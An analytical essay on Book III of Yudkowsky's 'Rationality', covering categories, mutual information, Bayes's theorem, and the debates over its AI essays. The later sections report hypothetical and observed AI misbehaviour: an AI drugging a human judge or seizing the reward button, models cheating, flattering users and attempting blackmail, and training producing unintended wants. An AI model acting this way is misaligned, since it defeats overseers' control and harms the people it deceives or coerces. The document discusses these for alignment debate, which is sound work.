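Yudkowsky does not conclude that people may define words however they like. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes thingspace, an imagined space in which each object is a point and each measurable property is a dimension. A robin's position includes its mass, its volume and millions of values for its DNA. Bigger robins are heavier, so robins lie roughly along a line when plotted by mass and volume alone. Birds as a whole form a cluster, with robins, sparrows and pigeons crowded near the centre and penguins and ostriches further out.

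On this account, the cluster exists before people notice it and make a category for it. A definition only has to point to the cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this well enough for birds, although penguins don't fly. Plato's followers are said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, then added "with broad nails" after Diogenes showed them a plucked chicken. Yudkowsky argues that a natural cluster may have no set of features shared by all its members and by nothing else, so a search for the perfect definition may never end.

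The later essays replace the picture of clusters with a measurement. *Entropy, and Short Codes* introduces entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, that someone needs to find out the state of a thing if they ask as efficiently as possible. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* then works through an example with two things. X has eight equally likely states, which takes 3 questions, and Y has four, which takes 2. Together they would normally take 5. But suppose that X and Y are always both in odd-numbered states or both in even-numbered ones. Only 16 of the 32 combinations are then possible, and 4 questions are enough. The saving is the mutual information, I, where H stands for entropy:

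I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit

Learning the state of either of two features can reduce the number of questions needed to determine the other, but only if the features have mutual information.

An efficient code gives short names to common things and longer names to rare ones. Yudkowsky applies this to an invented word, "wiggin", meaning a person with green eyes and black hair. Suppose one person in eight has green eyes, which takes 3 bits to say, and one in two has black hair, which takes 1. If the features are unrelated, one person in sixteen has both, and a word for the pair would take 4 bits, the same as naming both features. If everyone with green eyes has black hair, one person in eight is a wiggin and the word takes only 3. The word would also be useful if wiggins had something else in common, such as a taste for ketchup. If neither is true, Yudkowsky calls the word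 "a lie", because anyone who coins it implies that wiggins are worth telling apart from other people.

*Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* explains what the category itself contributes. In the example of X and Y, someone who knows whether the states are odd or even learns nothing more about Y from X. Similarly, once someone knows that a thing belongs to a good category, they learn little more about one of its features from another. Something that speaks Chinese probably wears clothes, but someone who already knows that it is human learns little more about its clothing from the fact that it speaks Chinese. Statisticians call a calculation "naive Bayes" if it assumes that features are independent once the category is known. The assumption is usually slightly false, but it saves an enormous amount of work. With the right kind of units, Network 2 is mathematically equivalent to naive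 Bayes, so the central unit that leaves people arguing over Pluto also lets them make quick and mostly accurate guesses.

Boundaries should also be simple unless there is a reason to complicate them. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of object and 2^1,024 ways of choosing which kinds a word covers, so nearly all possible categories are useless. Yudkowsky's example of a suspicious category is a word for all humans except black people. Someone who proposes it without giving a reason is like a detective who names a suspect without evidence.

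Readers noticed that Thingspace lacks an obvious way to measure distance. One raised the problem in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*. Every dimension can be scaled to have the same standard deviation or the same range, but both choices are arbitrary. A member of *Rationality Reading Group* asked whether two events ten minutes apart in one place are closer together than two events one second and 200 km apart, and thought the answer depended on whether one was studying cosmology or planning a holiday.

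This objection weakens the picture of clusters more than the measurement, because rescaling two features doesn't change the mutual information between them. But the mathematics doesn't determine which features to count, so someone still has to choose them.

### Arguing without the word

*Taboo Your Words* gives the practical advice. It is named after a party game in which a player has to make a partner guess a word without saying it or any of the obvious related words. Yudkowsky applies the rule to the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does and Barry says it does not. If neither may say "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes the air vibrate, and Barry has to say that nobody has an experience of hearing. Each can accept the other's statement. If "vibrate" causes trouble, they can ban that word too.

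The method leaves real disagreements in place. If Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry does not, they still disagree even if neither can use the word "human". The method can also uncover disagreements that a shared word was hiding. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that at least half of any group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years. He thought many of them would turn out to expect quite different things if they had to describe it without the term.

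In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky explains that a speaker replacing a word has to picture the thing as if for the first time, not just find a synonym. A baseball bat becomes a long wooden rod, narrow enough at one end to grip. He does the same with schools, asking what goes on in them once nobody calls it "education". This question is close to his complaint in the essays on goals about students who work only for the exam.

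The exercise helps less when a decision depends on the word itself. If a law exempts religions from tax, two people may agree on every fact about a group and still have to decide whether it counts as a religion, though describing the facts more exactly will help them.

### The mammography problem

Book III closes with *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, which begins with a medical problem. Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Most doctors in the studies Yudkowsky cites said between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% got it right. The answer is easier to see with 10,000 women:

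| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive result, 80 have cancer, which is 7.8%. Bayes's theorem does the same calculation with probabilities:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 7.8%

The doctors had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. They forgot how rare the disease is at that age. When researchers gave them the problem as counts of women, much as in the table, 46% answered correctly.

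Further tests are easy to add if one works with odds. The woman's odds of having cancer start at 1:99, and the positive mammogram multiplies them by 80/9.6, or 25/3. Yudkowsky then invents a second test, which is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 5% of the others, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 18. After both positive results, her odds are 450:297, a probability of about 60%. A third positive test, with a factor of 3.5, raises the probability to 84%.

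Multiplying in this way is valid only if the tests are independent both among women with cancer and among women without it. This is the assumption behind naive Bayes, and it is why an essay on probability belongs at the end of a book about minds. "Cancer" plays the same role in this calculation as "blegg" does in Network 2, and the test results correspond to colour and fur. A sorter who calls an object a blegg can expect it to contain vanadium with 98% confidence, and Bayes's theorem gives how much each feature should count in deciding what to call the object. Yudkowsky thinks people who use words well are doing something like this without knowing it.

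Yudkowsky argues that Bayes's theorem sets the limit on how much anyone can learn from a piece of evidence, and that scientific method is a special case of it. He disagrees with Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute theories but never confirm them. He argues that confirmation and refutation are both matters of probability, though refutation is much stronger.

The essay is least convincing on where the starting probabilities come from. Yudkowsky mostly jokes about this, then says that these probabilities are true or false like anything else and that studies can check them. That is right for breast cancer, where researchers can count patients, but it is much less clear what they would count to find the starting probability of a new theory of gravity. Yudkowsky now prefers a later guide, the *Bayes' Rule Guide*, to this essay.

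### The dispute over whales and borders

The main dispute about these essays is whether people may draw a category's boundary for reasons other than prediction. In "Where to Draw the Boundary?", Yudkowsky says that listing dolphins as fish is a mistake, even if whoever made the list calls it only a definition.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar list in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014). He imagines someone telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's word covers finned animals that live in the sea, which suits a king who has to decide whether to send fishermen or hunters. A biologist who cares about ancestry needs a different word, and neither of them is wrong. Alexander compares categories to national borders, which people draw for many reasons, including keeping the peace. He argues that a border cannot be false,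 though it can be a bad idea. He applies this to transgender people, and thinks there is good reason to categorize them by the gender they identify with, because doing so burdens others little and can spare transgender people great distress.

Zack M. Davis, another writer on LessWrong, answered in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019). He leaves gender out and argues from Yudkowsky's own premises. Davis accepts that people with different aims will care about different features, so a category of finned sea animals that includes dolphins can be a good one. But he argues that once someone has chosen the features, the position of the clusters is a matter of fact, and a boundary that ignores them makes predictions worse. In his view, someone who draws such a boundary to please people, and then says that definitions cannot be false, is hiding the fact that it makes predictions worse.

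Alexander and Davis agree about whales. Yudkowsky had already used the example of a palladium egg to show that the right classification depends on what someone wants to know. They disagree about whether a benefit unrelated to knowledge can justify a category boundary. Davis is closer to the sequence here, since mutual information does not depend on anyone's feelings. But that does not prove Alexander wrong, because mutual information is a measure of how well a category predicts, not of how much prediction matters compared with kindness. People also use words for courtesy and in law. Speakers can choose a considerate word and still reason with finer categories, but listeners may draw the usual inferences from the word. Neither essay measures how often that happens or how much harm it does.

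### Older work on concepts

Philosophers and psychologists had said much of this before 2008. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, compares the sequence with their work. The sequence mainly criticizes conceptual analysis, in which one philosopher proposes an exact definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first patches the definition. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood, whom Reason interviewed, traces this pattern from Plato's dialogues to David Lewis, who proposed an account of causation in the 1970s and kept revising it for decades.

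Ludwig Wittgenstein undermined the method in 1953 with the idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a category have overlapping similarities but need not all share any one feature. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, which holds that people organise a category around its most typical members. Yudkowsky uses findings of this kind, such as an experiment in which people thought a disease was more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins, apparently because robins are more typical birds. He also uses the psychological idea of basic-level categories to explain why people say "chair" more readily than "recliner" or "furniture", and why "chair" is the shortest of the three words.

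LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares the practical method to what philosophers call "unpacking" a term. The philosopher David Chalmers published a nearly identical method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011), three years after Yudkowsky's essay.

Reason concludes that recent analytic philosophy largely supports the sequence's view of meaning and reached it first, by a different route. Yudkowsky does name some of his sources, including Alfred Korzybski, who wrote that the map is not the territory, and the pragmatist William James.

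Livengood thinks that until the twentieth century most philosophers were not trying to describe how people use words. When Socrates asked what courage is, he wanted an account of courage itself, much as a physicist wants an account of gravity. Livengood believes Socrates was wrong to assume that there was an abstract object to find. But a philosopher who asks what causation is may not be arguing about a definition, any more than a physicist who asks what gravity is.

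## Reviews, readers' responses and the dispute over the AI essays

No critic seems to have reviewed Book III by itself. The 2015 reviews covered the whole ebook, and later arguments are about single essays. The closest thing to a response to Book III alone is the LessWrong reading group of late 2015, which discussed its three parts one at a time and raised the problem of measuring distance in thingspace.

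### Two reviews of the whole ebook

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, reviewed the ebook for The New Rambler under the title *Rifts in Rationality*. He discloses that he had given money to MIRI and spoken at one of its events. He thinks the book could improve people's thinking in general, and he has seen little evidence that schools do this beyond the elementary years. But he would not have teachers assign it, because it is too complex for most pupils and parts of it attack religion. He finds its explanation of Bayes's rule lucid but still finds Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, mysterious.

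Miller accepts much of Book III's argument about values. He explains that a superintelligent machine would calculate the same value of π as people do, but would have no reason to share wants that evolution gave humans by accident. One objection he lists is that reason alone might discover morality, in which case a clever enough machine would share human values or have better ones. Another is that the brain's existence may not show that people could build its equal within a thousand years, since evolution spent so much time and so many resources on it. The essays on evolution weaken this last objection, because they describe a process so slow and wasteful that its pace is a poor guide to how long engineers would need. Progress in AI since 2015 has also made a thousand years look far too long.

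Kevin Lacker's *Book Review of 'Rationality'* (2015) came out in two parts, the second covering Books III to VI. Lacker grew more fascinated as he read, partly because he disagreed and could not say exactly why. He says the evolution material implies that even unsettled science has one rational interpretation, so scientists who disagree must not be rational enough. This criticism fits the ebook's essays on quantum physics better than it fits Book III. In Book III's flour-beetle essay, Yudkowsky criticises biologists for a mistake that their own field had already corrected.

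Lacker's technical objection is stronger. He doubts that Bayesian methods work best outside simple cases, and his example is naive Bayes, the shortcut that Yudkowsky explains in the essays on words. With yes-or-no features, naive Bayes and a rival method, logistic regression, both add up a weight for each feature:

log odds = starting value + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Naive Bayes works out each feature's weight separately, as if the features were unrelated within each category. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so features that carry the same information split the weight between them. In the mammography problem, if a clinic enters one positive mammogram twice, naive Bayes multiplies the odds of 1:99 by 25/3 twice and gives a 41% chance of cancer, when the right answer is still 7.8%. Logistic regression, fitted to records with the same duplication, would give the two entries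 together the weight of one.

A full Bayesian calculation would also avoid the error, but Lacker argues that nobody can check every pair of features when there are very many. He suspects that gut feelings sometimes do what logistic regression does. A feature that usually accompanies an outcome can count against it once all the other features are included, so a person who overrules a gut feeling because of one visible probability may do worse. Lacker says he would change his mind if people who adopted the book's philosophy got better results at something practical, which he did not see happening in 2015.

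### Complaints from readers

The comments under the release post, *Rationality*, also concern the whole ebook, mostly its opening. One reader had meant to buy copies for other people but decided it would not help them. To this reader, the introductions seemed written for people who already knew the blog, and they had no hook, only an example about drawing balls from an urn. The reader said that terms such as "probability distribution" were left unexplained and that the links and mentions of Overcoming Bias meant nothing to an outsider. The reader also worried about a teenage relative from a very religious family, since the essays often use religion as their example of bad thinking.

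Bensinger agreed that the opening should draw people in better. He had chosen the urn because later essays return to it, including the one in Book III about parental grief. He promised a glossary and thought some technical asides could become footnotes. He would not remove the treatment of religion because he said doing so would require "an entirely new book". Another reader complained instead that the editors had softened vivid examples and left the book "a bit… neutered".

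These complaints probably apply more strongly to Book III, whose essays on entropy and mutual information are harder than the passages readers objected to.

Some readers finished it and were glad they had. One who listened to the audiobook said she had changed her mind in several small ways and become more confident in views she already held. She said the most important thing she learned was that hearing a narrator mention unusual ideas as if they were normal had made them feel normal to her. She later worked in AI safety.

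### How original the essays are

Miller remarks that many of Yudkowsky's insights come from economics, psychology and decision theory. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, had already made this case in detail, naming individual essays. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, was criticizing a colleague. He thought the shortage of citations made LessWrong's views look stranger than they were and the Sequences look more original than they were, and left readers with no way into the academic literature. He did not accuse Yudkowsky of taking other people's work.

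Muehlhauser's *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* covers several parts of Book III. He says that most of the evolution material is in any good evolution textbook, and that the tutorial on Bayes's theorem has equivalents in probability textbooks. He matches "Thou Art Godshatter" with research in neuroscience and economics on how complex human values are. For "How An Algorithm Feels From Inside", he cites two earlier or contemporary works that also turn philosophical problems into questions about how the mind produces them.

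Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never presented the evolution essays as original and that they credited their sources. He objected to the comparisons with philosophy, arguing that philosophers have written so much that anyone can find a conclusion resembling almost any other, and that the substance lies in the exact arguments. Saying that philosophical intuitions come from the brain, he argued, does not explain any particular one. He also complained that a reader had already announced on Twitter that the Sequences were mostly unoriginal. Muehlhauser answered that people he met usually made the opposite mistake, but he added a line saying that most of the content probably was original.

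The two men disagree about Book III less than their tone suggests. Both regard the evolution essays as an exposition of standard science, but they disagree about the essays on words. Yudkowsky has a point about "How An Algorithm Feels From Inside", since its two networks are a specific explanation of a specific confusion, but philosophers had largely reached his general view of meaning before him. One commenter thought citations would not remove the impression of insularity, and blamed the "high handed" way LessWrong writers treat difficult questions as obvious.

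### Language models and the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump grants a wish to get someone out of a burning building by blowing up the gas main. People had a reason to reread the essay once language models appeared, because a chatbot asked to help with the same rescue does not suggest an explosion.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that this should have made MIRI more optimistic. Barnett is concerned with what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He does not say that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. An AI could understand them without providing such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, whether an outcome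 is good, and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concludes that they could soon use such answers as the function. He leaves open how to make an AI care about that function.

He also collects evidence that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a commenter who had called controlling the Earth's destiny "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

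In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky answered a cruder version of the criticism, which was that he had expected AI to fail to understand people. When Barnett restated his own version under the essay, Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect judge of outcomes would leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. He added that the judge would have to exist physically, and that if it were a person pressing a button, a powerful AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the judging, since checking work is usually easier than producing it and simpler AI tools could help.

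MIRI was already drawing Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding and caring in its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes. The agenda points out that people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable do not then turn against contraception. A machine could likewise work out its makers' intentions without adopting them.

Still, several readers found the note hard to reconcile with the essay. One called it an implausible denial that the essay is a parable about AI. The text gives that reader some support, since it sorts genies by safety and intelligence and compares endlessly patching a wish with what the programmers do in "Artificial Addition".

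GPT-4 does not contradict the essay's stated conclusion, because a network trained on vast amounts of human writing is not a short wish, and the essay never says that a machine could not learn human judgement. It does undermine the impression many readers took away, that nobody could get hold of this judgement in a usable form before the machines became dangerous. Barnett's evidence is also limited, because GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions do not show how its judgement would hold up if a powerful system searched for whatever outcome scored highest, as the Outcome Pump does.

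A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. He said more simply that people on LessWrong around 2015 had imagined AI that followed a flawed goal rigidly to an extreme, but that language models mostly do what their users mean. The question is still open on LessWrong. A post in January 2025 asked whether the problem was solved, and writers were still linking to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2026.

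### Evolution as a model of AI training

Pope's April 2023 criticism of the evolution analogy mostly concerns sudden jumps in ability. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, taking perhaps 1.2 billion steps in twenty years, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes if each generation passed on only one part in 10,000 of what it learned. AI companies do not throw away learning on that scale, so he does not expect a similar jump.

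A shorter part of the essay, on goals, applies directly to Book III. Pope disputes the usual comparison, which treats people as a system that evolution trained in ancestral conditions and that went wrong in a world of sweets and contraceptives. He argues that evolution did not train anyone now living. It built brains that learn from rewards, and each person learns in the world they grow up in. In Pope's view, ancestral and modern humans are therefore two separate training runs, and the difference between them does not show what one trained system will do in new surroundings.

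The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and this prompted replies. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that explaining one event in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence altogether, since the same rule would exclude most historical comparisons. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's history misleading, especially his claim that what other animals learn dies with them.

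Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" updates Book III's argument about the taste for sugar with the example of sucralose, a sweetener people invented even though it provides almost no energy. The book predicts that AI will also develop wants its makers could not have foreseen.

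Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* says it should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read, while Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses it as a string of thought experiments and unexamined premises. Some readers attacked its sucralose example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that too much sugar now makes people ill and less fertile, so sucralose moves them closer to what evolution selects for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want a future full of people like themselves, which makes them at least partly aligned with spreading their genes. Contraception is a better example for Yudkowsky than sweetener, though people who use it often have children too.

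The most detailed attack came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the matter, since they wrote it for the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their main objection is that natural selection changes only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent resembles a child's learning more than it resembles evolution. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in that case training does produce the intended values.

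The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, says that evolution and AI training differ but have much in common. Both blindly adjust a system's internals until its behaviour fits. It adds that a machine can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and can imitate friendliness without being friendly. That is a fair warning against inferring a chatbot's motives from its friendly manner. But Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone could doubt a colleague who brings biscuits to the office in the same way, and that suspicion needs specific evidence. The supplement offers cases of AI models cheating, flattering users and attempting blackmail, but Barnett and colleagues consider these all very human faults, not signs of alien wants.

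Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied to another critic that the book does not try to justify the near-certainty in its title. That makes the analogy easier to defend, because it only has to show that training can produce unintended wants.

One LessWrong writer has suggested comparing AI training with selective breeding instead. This would suit Book III well, since its cannibal flour beetles came from an experiment that bred for small groups and reliably produced them. The example avoids much of Pope's objection because it needs no claim about ancestral environments, but it supports the narrower conclusion that trainers should worry about every way of scoring well on their measure.

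### "Artificial Addition" and trained machines

Of the AI essays, "Artificial Addition" has held up worst. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 without first working out what intelligence is. They used something very close to two of the proposals the essay mocks, faster computers and learning from the Web, along with further training by reward.

Yudkowsky's expectation was common. Collier's *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the new book, says that mainstream researchers in 2008 also saw little potential in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Lacker, despite his doubts about the ebook, thought in 2015 that AI still lacked a basic architecture. Yudkowsky has since admitted that he was too sceptical of neural networks. In a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he counted GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as some evidence for those who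 expected scale to work, but not enough to convince him that a vastly larger version would match people. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* takes the opposite view, that deep learning has repeatedly improved more through scale than through clever design.

The parable's central advice was therefore wrong as a guide to building capable machines, because people can give a machine an ability without understanding that ability. Its criticism of typing in facts one at a time has held up much better, because a trained network learns patterns that apply to cases nobody listed. By 2017 MIRI had come to favour learning, at least for values. In its technical agenda for that year, it said that programmers could hardly write a rule for recognising cats but can build a system that learns to recognise them, and it proposed that systems learn human values in the same way.

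The parable is also right that not understanding how a skill works is a real lack, even though people produced the skill without that understanding. Developers cannot learn a trained model's goals by reading its code, as they could with a program they had written by hand. Instead, they release a model, watch for bad behaviour and train it away. Barnett and colleagues say this is how language models became so much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution. Collier does not admire the new book, but she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that fixes that worked on a small model of 2023 may not work on much more capable and independent ones.
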